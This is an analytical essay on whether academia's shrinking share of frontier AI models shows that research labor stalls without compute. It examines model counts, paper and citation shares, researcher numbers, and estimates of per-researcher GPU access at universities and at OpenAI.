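# Academia's shrinking share of frontier AI and what it shows about research without compute

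## The argument, and the terms needed to follow it

Universities used to build most large machine-learning models, but companies now do. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) puts academia's share of the largest models at about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Over the same period, companies pulled far ahead of universities in computing power, or "compute", and this gap is now called the compute divide. Universities still employ many AI researchers.

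Some people who forecast AI progress draw a general lesson from this, namely that research labor does not get far without compute. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Universities employ many capable AI researchers.
2. Those researchers have little compute.
3. They produce a tiny share of frontier advances, meaning the most capable systems of the day and the methods behind them.
4. No other difference between universities and companies accounts for that tiny share.
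5. So research labor stalls when compute is scarce.

The numbered form is a reconstruction. The nearest public statement is a remark by Tamay Besiroglu, first author of the paper on the compute divide, in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu said that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from labs rich in GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and "not in the GPU-poor parts of the world, like academia". As further evidence, he said that software has tended to improve at about the pace of hardware, and that software progress in AI sped up just when developers began to use far more compute. He added that many of the big innovations of the previous five years were ways of using more chips, as was the earlier transformer (the 2017 architecture behind today's language models). He drew the fairly modest conclusion that hardware matters a great deal and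 that labor and compute work best together. He did not argue that labor alone is worthless, or go through the other ways in which universities differ from companies.

Patel was not persuaded. Companies with less compute have beaten richer ones, he said, citing OpenAI's early lead over Google DeepMind. Ege Erdil, the other guest, answered that this is to be expected when research needs two inputs, since a lab with plenty of chips can still be short of good judgment. More relevant here, Erdil conceded that nobody has ever seen what would happen if the whole industry had thirty times less compute. Studying a single researcher with few chips is a poor substitute for that experiment, because she still benefits from what better-equipped people discover (economists call this a spillover).

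The university comparison is appealing largely because it covers a whole sector with plenty of people and few chips, which looks like the missing experiment. Erdil's caveat still applies. University researchers read company papers and download company models, so their output is probably higher than labor alone would produce.

Other analysts take the falling academic share as a sign that compute has grown more slowly in universities than in companies. This weaker claim implies nothing about the value of labor.

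### Training runs, experiments, progress and notable models

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using data, to improve the model's predictions. The process that produces the finished model is called a training run. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

Before starting a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, developers test their ideas in experiments, which are usually smaller or shorter runs. Together, these experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that never fed directly into a public product. A group that is short of chips therefore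 has trouble doing research as well as building the final model. Small experiments are not always enough, because their results may not hold in larger runs. An essay on software progress from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability with less training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations answers 80% of the questions on some test. A year later, after someone improves the training method or cleans up the data, a new model reaches 80% with 5 × 10^23 operations, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The developer could train with fewer operations, but is more likely to use the full 10^24 and get a model that would have taken 2 × 10^24 before the improvement.

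The real gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a standard measure of prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that cover more than this one measure vary widely. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of two to fifty, and suggests that much of the gain probably comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms.

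Besiroglu and colleagues call a model notable if its citations put it in the top tenth of AI publications from its period, if it is historically important, or if it advanced the state of the art. A notable model need not be expensive or a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time of its release. A bigger problem for the argument is that a count of models can miss important ideas. A university group could invent a method that halves every company's training costs and not appear in the count.

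### Why forecasters care

AI systems have begun to do AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, and that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that could design its own successor. The dispute is largely about the compute condition.

Research labor of this kind can multiply in a way that human labor cannot. In the same interview, Patel described a company with a fixed stock of chips, on which copies of an AI system work as researchers. If the copies find a way to run themselves with half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger team looks for the next saving. Experiments also need less compute. Besiroglu's offhand guess was that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper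 in about two years. Chip stocks grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year, or roughly elevenfold over two years.

The strongest version of the forecast requires no new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the small research organization Forethought, argues that software progress alone could plausibly bring accelerating advances with hardware held constant. That feedback loop runs down if labor stalls without compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop currently sustains itself only if each one-unit rise in model capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure since coding agents arrived at around 9%, though probably rising. They list a shortage of compute for experiments among the factors that could weaken the loop later. In a short note for METR (2026),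 an organization that measures what AI systems can do, two of them judged the evidence for each possible bottleneck less than overwhelming. Because direct evidence is so thin, a real case of abundant labor and scarce compute would be very useful.

### Three things "stalls" could mean

People who use the university comparison tend to conflate three conclusions. The first is that compute is necessary, so there is no progress without any. The second is that compute is the main constraint at the margin, meaning that a little more compute would help more than a little more labor. The third is that extra labor adds nothing.

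A toy formula keeps them apart. Suppose, with exponents made up for the purpose, that

progress = compute^0.7 × labor^0.3

If compute is zero, progress is zero, so compute is necessary. A 1% increase in compute raises progress by about 0.7%, while a 1% increase in labor raises it by about 0.3%, so compute is also the main constraint. Economists call these percentages elasticities. Even with compute fixed, ten times the labor about doubles progress, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and a thousand times the labor multiplies it by about eight.

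Extra labor would add nothing only if research needed its inputs in fixed proportions. For example, if every experiment takes one researcher and a hundred chips, and all the chips are busy, a newly hired researcher has to wait.

Between these cases is one where software progress can speed up, but only to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through an example in which compute is a hard bottleneck and more labor helps less and less. Under one moderate assumption about how poorly labor replaces compute, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers raises the pace of software progress to only about thirty times today's. Progress would then slow again, because ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments. This would still be an enormous acceleration, so the claim that compute is a bottleneck is much easier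 to defend than the claim that nothing much will happen.

Of the three claims, the record of universities could lend some support to the one that compute is the main constraint. It isn't needed to show that compute is necessary, which hardly anyone disputes. It cannot by itself show that extra labor adds nothing, because the toy formula, in which labor does count, also gives a tiny share: a sector with as many researchers as its rival and a thousandth of the compute would make about 0.8% as much progress. Finding out what labor adds requires a case where labor changed and compute stayed about the same, such as a period when universities hired many more AI researchers and bought few new chips.

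### Facts that bear on each premise

A headcount of researchers helps the argument only if the people counted are trying to make AI models more capable, and many academics are not. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles et al.) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found more worry about talent and data than about compute, except among those who already used a great deal of compute. Two members of the survey team explained in an interview with AIhub (2024) that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that need little. That weakens the first premise, because people who never attempted a frontier advance are no evidence that such advances are out of reach. It also gives the argument some support, because scarce compute may be what steered those people away.

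The best-supported premise is that universities have little compute. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) estimates that companies have over a thousand times as much. The argument depends on how much compute each researcher can use for experiments, though, and total holdings are only a rough measure of that because companies also use chips to serve customers. A finding that academics and company researchers doing similar work have similar amounts would seriously weaken the argument. Gelles et al. found few differences in how concerned the two groups were about compute, but their broad survey probably included few people from the handful of labs at the frontier.

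Besiroglu and colleagues' fall from 65% to 10% is academia's share of models in the top quarter by compute among their contemporaries. A sector without chips drops out of such a count almost by definition. The fall is therefore good evidence of a compute divide, but using it to show that labor without compute produces little is partly circular. A better test would trace the methods inside current models back to where people first worked them out. Stanford HAI credits academics with nearly all of AI's core technologies, but this is weak evidence against the argument because the claim reaches back to the 1960s, long before training took thousands of chips. The relevant ideas are recent ones, from years when universities were already far behind in compute.

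The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that nothing else explains the gap, and this premise has the least evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues themselves point to scarce engineering expertise and more varied research aims in universities, as well as to money and access to clusters. A university that acquired a large cluster and soon began producing frontier work would be good evidence for the premise, as would a strong company team that lost its chips and fell behind. Possible evidence against it comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogued 36 training innovations used in two leading models, Meta's LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. If many of the 36 took little enough compute for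 a university lab to have found them, a shortage of chips does not explain why universities did not find more of them.

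## How academia's share has changed, by models, papers and citations

The claim that universities produce a tiny share of frontier advances usually comes from a count of models. The best-known count is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey that draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database lists 95 models for 2025. Companies made 87, universities and companies together made five, other kinds of organization made two, and academia alone made one, or about 1%.

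University researchers wrote about 68% of the AI papers published in 2024, and more of that year's most-cited papers than company researchers did. People arguing about compute tend to cite academia's 1% share of models instead, the measure that compute affects most directly.

### Who builds the models

University teams released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*.

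The change was greater among very large models. Companies made 11% of the ten models with the most parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2010 and 96% in 2021, both as three-year averages. Besiroglu and colleagues ranked models by training compute instead and found a similar shift. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81% of the large models. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

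University training runs were also much smaller. The largest academic model trained on unlabeled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest company model.

Academia's share depends on how joint work is counted. Besiroglu and colleagues found that collaborations between sectors have produced about 20% of large models since 2012, up from single-digit percentages in the early 2000s. When a university helps to build a company's model, academia's own share doesn't rise. In the 2025 data, Tsinghua University in Beijing is credited with four models and the University of Illinois with three. Only one model that year came from academia alone, so at least five of those seven credits must be for work with partners outside academia. Counting every model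 that universities made alone or with companies raises academia's 2025 share from 1% to about 6%.

That is still small, and universities are also far behind in the long-run totals. Since 2014, Stanford and Tsinghua have each contributed to 26 notable models, more than any other university, while Google has contributed to 191.

### How a model gets onto the list

Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand, and their rules explain part of academia's tiny share. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, achieved the best performance of its day on a recognized benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), or is historically significant. It can also qualify on cost alone, if the compute for training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the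 cost of the most expensive training run so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models they judge to be equally important.

The cost test weakens the count as evidence about compute, because a developer who spends enough gets a model onto the list even if its methods are entirely standard. So when companies have the chips and universities don't, some of the gap in notable models follows from the definition. The test of monthly users also favors companies, since they have the customers.

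A university group with little compute has to get into Epoch AI's dataset some other way, most plausibly through citations, which take years to build up. The citation threshold may also have risen. Epoch's dataset page has listed it as 1,000, while the documentation lists it as 5,000. The number of notable models for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the two editions of the AI Index, as one would expect if a higher threshold had excluded some older papers.

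Epoch AI's database excludes work that doesn't include a trained model. Its documentation gives the example of an early theoretical work on learning machines, which the staff consider historically significant but leave out because nobody trained anything. A more relevant omission is *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper that uses small models to examine how performance changes with compute. Epoch AI excludes it because it has too few citations, uses little compute and doesn't try to set a record. Those criteria are reasonable for a database of models, but they mean that a count of notable models leaves out small-scale research on scaling, which researchers with few chips can do and large developers can use.

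The list is also incomplete for the newest years. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The 2025 edition of the AI Index listed 61 notable models for 2024, with 55 from companies and none from academia alone. In a footnote, Stanford HAI warned against reading too much into the zero, because academic papers often take years to become prominent. A year later, the total for 2024 had grown to 98. If any of the added models came from universities alone, the zero is out of date. People still repeat it without the warning, including in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an otherwise careful article on unequal access to research funding.

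The 2025 edition also put industry's share of notable models at 60% for 2023 and about 90% for 2024. Part of that roughly 30-point jump is probably due to timing, since well-known company models go onto the list first and academic ones later. The count of one academic model in 2025 comes from a snapshot taken in February 2026 and could rise for the same reason.

The decline isn't just a product of Epoch AI's rules. Besiroglu and colleagues knew that the criteria favored companies, so they excluded models that qualified only because they were widely used or deployed in a notable setting. They still found that academia's share fell from about 65% to about 10%. They also counted a model as highly cited if it ranked in the top tenth for work from the same five years, which is fairer to recent models than a fixed number of citations. Ranking models by compute still makes their result somewhat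 circular.

### Who writes the papers

Universities' share of AI papers hardly changed while they were losing their place among model builders. Academic institutions accounted for 85.9% of AI publications in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index. Annual output more than doubled in that time, from about 102,000 papers to more than 242,000. The stable share might suggest that labor without compute is still useful for some kinds of research, but it is weak evidence, because papers cost much less to produce than frontier models and no one disputes that academics are still working.

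The 2026 edition gives a much lower figure for 2024, with academia at 68.1%, government at 12.4%, industry at 11.5% and nonprofits at 4.6%. A fall of 17 points in one year, after ten flat years, looks more like a change in the data than a change in who does research. Academia's share of Chinese papers supposedly fell from 84.5% to about 55% over the same twelve months. The proportion of papers with no known country also jumped, from about 21% to 39%, and Stanford HAI thinks this probably reflects changes in the coverage of the underlying records. Its sector shares leave out papers whose authors have no known affiliation. If university papers lost their affiliation data more often than others did, academia's share would drop even if university researchers wrote as much as before. Universities still write most AI papers, but it is unclear whether their true share is nearer two-thirds or five-sixths.

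*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers 12,520 AI preprints from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025. Preprints are papers posted online before peer review. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort them by author affiliation, and it got 93% right on a sample of 100 that they checked by hand. Among the papers with a clear affiliation, purely academic teams wrote about 62% in 2021 and 65% in 2025. Purely corporate teams wrote about 9% in both years, and mixed teams wrote the rest.

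More than a third of the 2025 preprints had no clear affiliation, which could have made the comparison unreliable. The two researchers checked 50 such papers by hand for each year and found that most came from universities. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic and 30% mixed. Dividing the unlabeled papers in those proportions leaves academia's share at about 64%.

Industry's share also depends heavily on how joint papers are counted. In 2025, industry produced 9% of the classified preprints if only papers by purely corporate teams are counted, and 35% if every paper with a company author is. The often-quoted growth of industry's presence at leading AI conferences, from 22% of papers in 2000 to 38% in 2020, also includes any paper with at least one company co-author. The two sectors do collaborate, but they remain fairly separate. In every major subfield they examined, Maganur and Kejriwal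 found fewer mixed papers than there would be if authors teamed up at random.

### Which topics academics left

Academia can keep a steady share of all papers while the topics of those papers shift. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for such a shift in about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They measured how often abstracts from 2012 to 2021 used words associated with large-scale computing, such as "GPU", "parallelism", "billion" and "expensive". A 10% rise in the frequency of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers written by purely academic teams across all the subfields, and with a 2.76% fall in language modeling, the subfield closest to today's frontier systems. Over the same years, the words became 33% more frequent in company abstracts and 17.8% more frequent in academic ones.

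This is the best evidence in their paper that academics have retreated from compute-heavy work, although it's a correlation and the effect per 10% is modest. The academic-only proportion can also fall without university researchers leaving a topic, if companies start working on it or if academics start writing papers with company co-authors. In those cases universities may be doing as much work on the topic as ever. Counting words in abstracts is a crude way to measure compute use, too, although Besiroglu and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the word list don't alter the general picture.

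Two other findings support the idea of a retreat. In language processing, prominent company papers often deal with the engineering of large training runs, such as how to split a model across many chips or keep a long run stable, while top academic papers mostly don't. Academics also began studying models that companies had already trained, such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, the number of papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

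Some of that work may well have helped people build better models, but none of it can have shown how to train a much larger model from scratch, which was the source of a good deal of the progress in language modeling.

### Who gets cited

Counting papers treats a forgettable one and a famous one alike. To get at influence, Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year and sorts them by the authors' sector. The 2025 edition gives this breakdown (two papers from 2022 had authors of unknown sector, so that row adds up to 98):

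| Year | Academia alone | Industry alone | Academia and industry together | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

For 2024, the 2026 edition reports that industry's number fell again, to six, with academia still in first place.

Stanford HAI describes academia as consistently producing the most top-cited papers. For 2022 that depends on counting joint papers by universities and companies separately, because at least 54 of the 98 papers had a company author. In 2023 at least 32 of 100 did, so industry's share fell even when joint papers are included. Google's total, including joint papers, fell from 20 in 2022 to eight in 2023 and seven in 2024.

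Earlier research was more favorable to companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reviews several studies of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among them, Färber and Tampakis (2024) found that papers with corporate co-authors attracted more citations, and Liang and colleagues (2024) found that industry teams dominated the state-of-the-art models. A wider comparison across 20 benchmarks found that companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time in the early 2020s.

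These results conflict with the top-100 lists less than they seem to, because average citations per paper and counts of top-100 papers measure different things, and companies write far fewer papers. In 2023 companies wrote about 7% of all AI publications and contributed to at least 32% of the most-cited ones. The comparison is loose because Stanford HAI's count of all papers has no separate category for joint work, but it suggests that papers with company authors were still unusually influential. The studies of language processing also mostly cover the years before industry's numbers in the top 100 dropped in 2023.

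Recent top-100 lists will also change, because papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations. It isn't obvious which sector will gain. Papers from well-known labs get noticed at once, which would favor companies in the early count, while university papers may be noticed later. If so, academia's lead in the 2024 list could widen.

### What company secrecy does to the numbers

Stanford HAI says industry has fewer top-cited papers because many company labs now publish less often or disclose less when they do publish. This is plausible, and other data support it. In 2020, developers published the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it under an open-source license for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data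 or the length of the training run for several of their most compute-intensive models.

There were earlier signs that companies were reluctant to share. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of those by purely academic teams came with code. After adjusting for year of publication and number of authors, they estimated that the rate for purely corporate teams was about 32 percentage points lower, at roughly 49%. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, but the difference was statistically significant. They also point out that companies have good reasons to publish, such as attracting recruits and investors, which may be why so many of the influential papers of 2021 and 2022 had company authors. The balance evidently changed after that, probably because of the commercial value of language models.

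Secrecy affects the three measures differently. It has little effect on the count of notable models, because a model can be listed even if the company selling access to it publishes nothing about how it works. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available through an API, a paid connection that lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Epoch AI can often estimate a model's training compute even when the company keeps it secret.

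When companies publish less of their research, universities' share of influential papers can rise sharply even if neither group gets better or worse at research. In a made-up example, universities and companies each have 20 excellent ideas a year and publish all of them, so half of the influential papers come from universities. If companies then keep 15 of their ideas to themselves, universities write 20 of the 25 influential papers, or 80%. Real withholding of this kind would produce the same pattern as the recent top-100 lists. The fall in industry's count from 19 to six is therefore poor evidence that important work is moving back to universities. It would also be a mistake to treat academia's strong showing in citations as offsetting its weak showing in models, because the errors in the two measures don't cancel out.

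Secrecy can also make academic research more useful, at least to other academics. When companies keep a method private, a university team that works it out independently and publishes it gets the credit and the citations, even though a large lab may have been using the method for a year. Citation counts don't show whether a method was new or a rediscovery. Rediscoveries are still some evidence of what labor can do without compute, since the university team had to find the method with the chips it had.

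### Which measure says most about algorithmic progress

None of these statistics measures algorithmic progress. The count of notable models is the least helpful, though it is the one people quote. A developer can set a record by spending ten times as much on last year's methods, which improves capability without improving algorithms.

Academia's share of all AI papers measures research effort spread across many topics. Of about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, about 34,000, or 13%, dealt with generative AI, the category that includes language models, while 118,000 dealt with computer vision. Much of this work was not aimed at making frontier models cheaper to train.

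Citations come closest to showing whether academic research lowers the cost of training a frontier model, because researchers tend to cite methods they use, but the connection is still weak. The most-cited publications of 2023 included technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM-E, and people often cite such reports just to identify the model they tested. A training method that saves compute might be well known inside a few labs and get modest citations elsewhere. The 42 purely academic papers in the 2023 list are decent evidence that university researchers, most of them without much compute, still produce work that many others use, but very little evidence that this work makes frontier training cheaper.

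The third premise of the argument about labor requires academia's share of *methods* to be tiny, but the only tiny share on record is its share of *models*. If universities contributed 1% of the useful methods, there would be a shortfall for scarce compute to explain. If they contributed close to 40%, there would be no stall, and the lack of academic frontier models would show only that building one is expensive.

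Zhao and colleagues tracked methods more directly. They extracted the names of methods, tools, datasets and evaluation criteria from language-processing papers published between 2000 and 2022, then compared those mentioned in academic and company papers. The two sets became more alike over time, especially after a major technical change. Citations between the sectors also became more balanced, as academia became less dominant as a source of knowledge for companies. In that field, at least up to 2022, universities and companies seem to have contributed about equally to published ideas. Universities had lost their earlier lead, but their share of ideas was still far above their 1% share of models. The comparison leaves out anything companies didn't publish, and it ends in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, just before industry's top-cited papers declined in number.

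## How many researchers and how much compute universities have

The argument depends on universities having plenty of researchers and few chips. Analysts estimate both from author lists, surveys and company disclosures. By the best available estimates, a researcher at a leading lab has roughly a thousand times as much compute as a typical university researcher, though the true ratio could be a few times smaller or larger. The evidence that universities have plenty of researchers is weaker, because most academic AI research has little to do with the methods behind language models.

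### Counting the researchers

Stanford HAI reports figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people with visible AI output, such as papers, datasets or models. For 2025, Zeki found about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart add up to about 523,000, but Zeki doesn't cover China, so the world total must be much higher.

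These counts combine universities and companies, and they don't separate out doctoral students, who run many of the experiments in university groups. If researchers divide between the sectors roughly as papers do, with about two-thirds in universities, the 21 countries have about 350,000 academic AI researchers. This is a crude estimate, since someone who once wrote a paper on recognizing crop diseases counts as much as someone who works on language models every day.

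Conference attendance gives a narrower count. NeurIPS drew about 26,400 people in 2025, and the 16 large conferences that Stanford HAI tracks drew about 101,000 in total. Many people go to several conferences, and the totals include company staff and online attendees, so probably tens of thousands of academics regularly take part in mainstream machine-learning research.

Leading labs don't regularly publish how many researchers they have. For OpenAI, a reasonable assumption is 2,000 people who design, code or run experiments, though 1,000 or 4,000 would also be defensible, depending mostly on how many engineers one includes. With 2,000, the widest count of academic researchers comes to about 175 for every one at OpenAI.

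### How much academic labor goes into language models

That ratio greatly overstates the labor that bears on frontier models. The best data on what academics work on come from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025), a study led by MIT researchers. They started with 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks). The search found 5,889 papers. They added about 600 rejected or withdrawn submissions from ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes them, for a total of 6,517.

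The share of accepted papers about foundation models rose from about 2% in 2022 to about 35% in 2024. Most of these papers were about using or adapting existing models. About 49% dealt with inference, which means running a finished model, and 36% with post-training, the later stage that turns a general model into a useful assistant or specialist. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. Of the papers, 47% proposed a new algorithm, and most of the rest were empirical studies or datasets.

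These percentages give a rough estimate of how much research aims at general language-model methods. Counting only pre-training papers gives 13% of 35%, or about 5% of the papers at leading conferences in 2024. Counting every new algorithm for a foundation model gives 47% of 35%, or about 16%. The shares of all AI research are lower, about 2% and 6%, because generative AI accounts for only 13% of all AI publications. These estimates assume that academics choose topics in the same proportions as everyone else, but academics probably do less pre-training than company researchers.

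University authors led 4,851 of the 6,517 papers in the study, judging by the senior author's affiliation. In a survey of 229 first authors, who answered for 312 papers, the average project had 4.6 active contributors and lasted about 161 days. If everyone worked full time, the average paper took about two person-years, and academia's foundation-model papers took roughly 9,800 person-years over three years, or 3,300 a year. About 440 of those went into pre-training, or about 1,550 if pre-training is defined loosely.

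The estimate is too high in one respect, because most people work on more than one project at a time. It is too low in others, because it leaves out work that never reached these eight conferences and averages 2024 with two quieter years. Even so, it is tiny next to 350,000 researchers. The academic labor on general language-model methods may be about as large as the research staff of one or a few leading labs. If so, universities are a poor example of abundant labor, and they produce a small share of frontier advances partly because few academics work on them.

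Scarce compute may have caused that. Hao and colleagues found that the pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others, so pre-training is the work that a group with few chips has the most reason to avoid.

### What a university researcher can use

A few universities now have substantial clusters. According to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025), the university has passed 5,000 GPUs. More than 1,000 of its new GPUs will nearly double the capacity of its Center for Generative AI, which will use them for work that needs hundreds of GPUs running together. The University of Florida's HiPerGator, which ranked first in 2025 among supercomputers owned by US universities, has 504 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200's peak speed is a little over twice an H100's, so the 504 chips amount to roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents.

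Departments have far less compute. The University of Chicago's computer science AI Cluster, which serves people doing research with the department's faculty, had 158 GPUs in May 2026. Only 14 were H100s, and most of the others were slower models better suited to running AI systems than to training them. The whole cluster's peak speed was less than that of 50 H100s.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) covers campus-wide clusters at about 50 leading US universities. Each cluster typically has a few hundred to a few thousand computers, some with GPUs, and researchers from every discipline share it. There is no reliable total for the chips in these clusters, but a generous upper limit is 250,000 H100-equivalents, which assumes that all 50 universities have as many GPUs as UT Austin and that every GPU is as fast as an H100.

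The number of chips one person can get matters more for research. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of academics about the GPUs available to them individually or for a single project. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some at the higher end could use four for weeks, or between eight and 16 for days. The usual models were a desktop graphics card that cost about $1,300, a workstation card, and the A100, the data-center chip that came before the H100. Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17% pre-trained models with under a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Allen and Taufer add that 85% of the academics in a 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing.

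Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth over three weeks in April 2024. People unhappy with their computing resources may have been more likely to reply, and the hardware covered by the survey is now two generations old. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites figures showing that 66% of scientists rate their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower and that only 10% have state-of-the-art hardware. Those figures probably come from Khandelwal's survey, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The 2025 paper also describes much worse conditions in Africa, where it says about 5% of AI researchers have the compute for complex tasks and the rest depend on limited free tools.

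Two larger studies of published papers support the figure of four GPUs. The accepted papers in Hao and colleagues' sample used a median of four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from the main programs of three leading language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. The median hardware reported in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, the same as four A100 GPUs.

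Both studies have patchy data because many authors don't state what hardware they used. Only about 17% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample gave a number of GPUs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number in the paper with the first author's survey answer. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases and fewer in 15%. Some who reported more explained that they had left experiments out of the final version. The true median may therefore be somewhat above four.

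The United States also has a national program, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), that gives researchers and teachers access to computing they don't own. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or roughly 360 a year. If each team had five members, that would be 4,500 people, about 2% of the AI authors and inventors that Zeki counts in the United States. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations center, which is now working out how a permanent version of the program will run.

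Older national computing programs have helped well-off universities most. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, accounted for about 71% of users and about three-quarters of the computing time. So shared national machines probably haven't done much to reduce the differences between universities.

### One lab and the world's chips

Stanford HAI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. On the generous assumption above, the 50 universities would have 250,000, or about 1.5% of that total.

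The estimate of 17.1 million, based on sales data, is probably a bit low. It shows growth of only about half a million in the last quarter of 2025, after nearly four million the quarter before, which suggests that some data had not yet come in. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million by the end of the year. Because chips take time to install, Epoch AI thinks that between 12 and 16 million were running.

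OpenAI had about 1.7 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated this from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI said its data centers could draw, using the specifications of Nvidia's hardware. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a broadly similar answer. The total leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add 25%, or 50% at most. Those chips serve customers, so they don't matter much for research.

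Other leading developers are less open about their compute. Epoch AI's best guesses are a million or more H100-equivalents for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Google owned about five million, but it rents many of them to customers and uses others for products such as recommendation systems. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, therefore probably had less than half. Epoch AI describes all of these estimates as more tentative than its usual work. Even a 50% error would make little difference to a comparison with universities, since OpenAI alone had about 1,400 times as much compute as HiPerGator's B200s.

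### Compute per researcher, step by step

OpenAI is the best lab for estimating compute per researcher because its total compute is the most certain. No reliable public figure exists for the share it used for research at the end of 2025. If that share was half, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, its 2,000 researchers had an average of 425 each.

An academic project with four A100s has the equivalent of about 1.26 H100s, since an A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 about 990 trillion. Hao and colleagues' survey found a median of four active contributors per project. If they share the chips equally, each has about 0.315 of an H100. Dividing 425 by 0.315 gives a ratio of about 1,350.

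Several of these inputs are guesses, so the table also shows a low and a high case.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Share used for research | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| OpenAI researchers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute per OpenAI researcher | 128 | 425 | 1,190 |
| Academic project's GPUs (H100-equivalents) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
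| People sharing them | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the time available | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Compute per academic | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ratio | about 100 | about 1,350 | about 7,500 |

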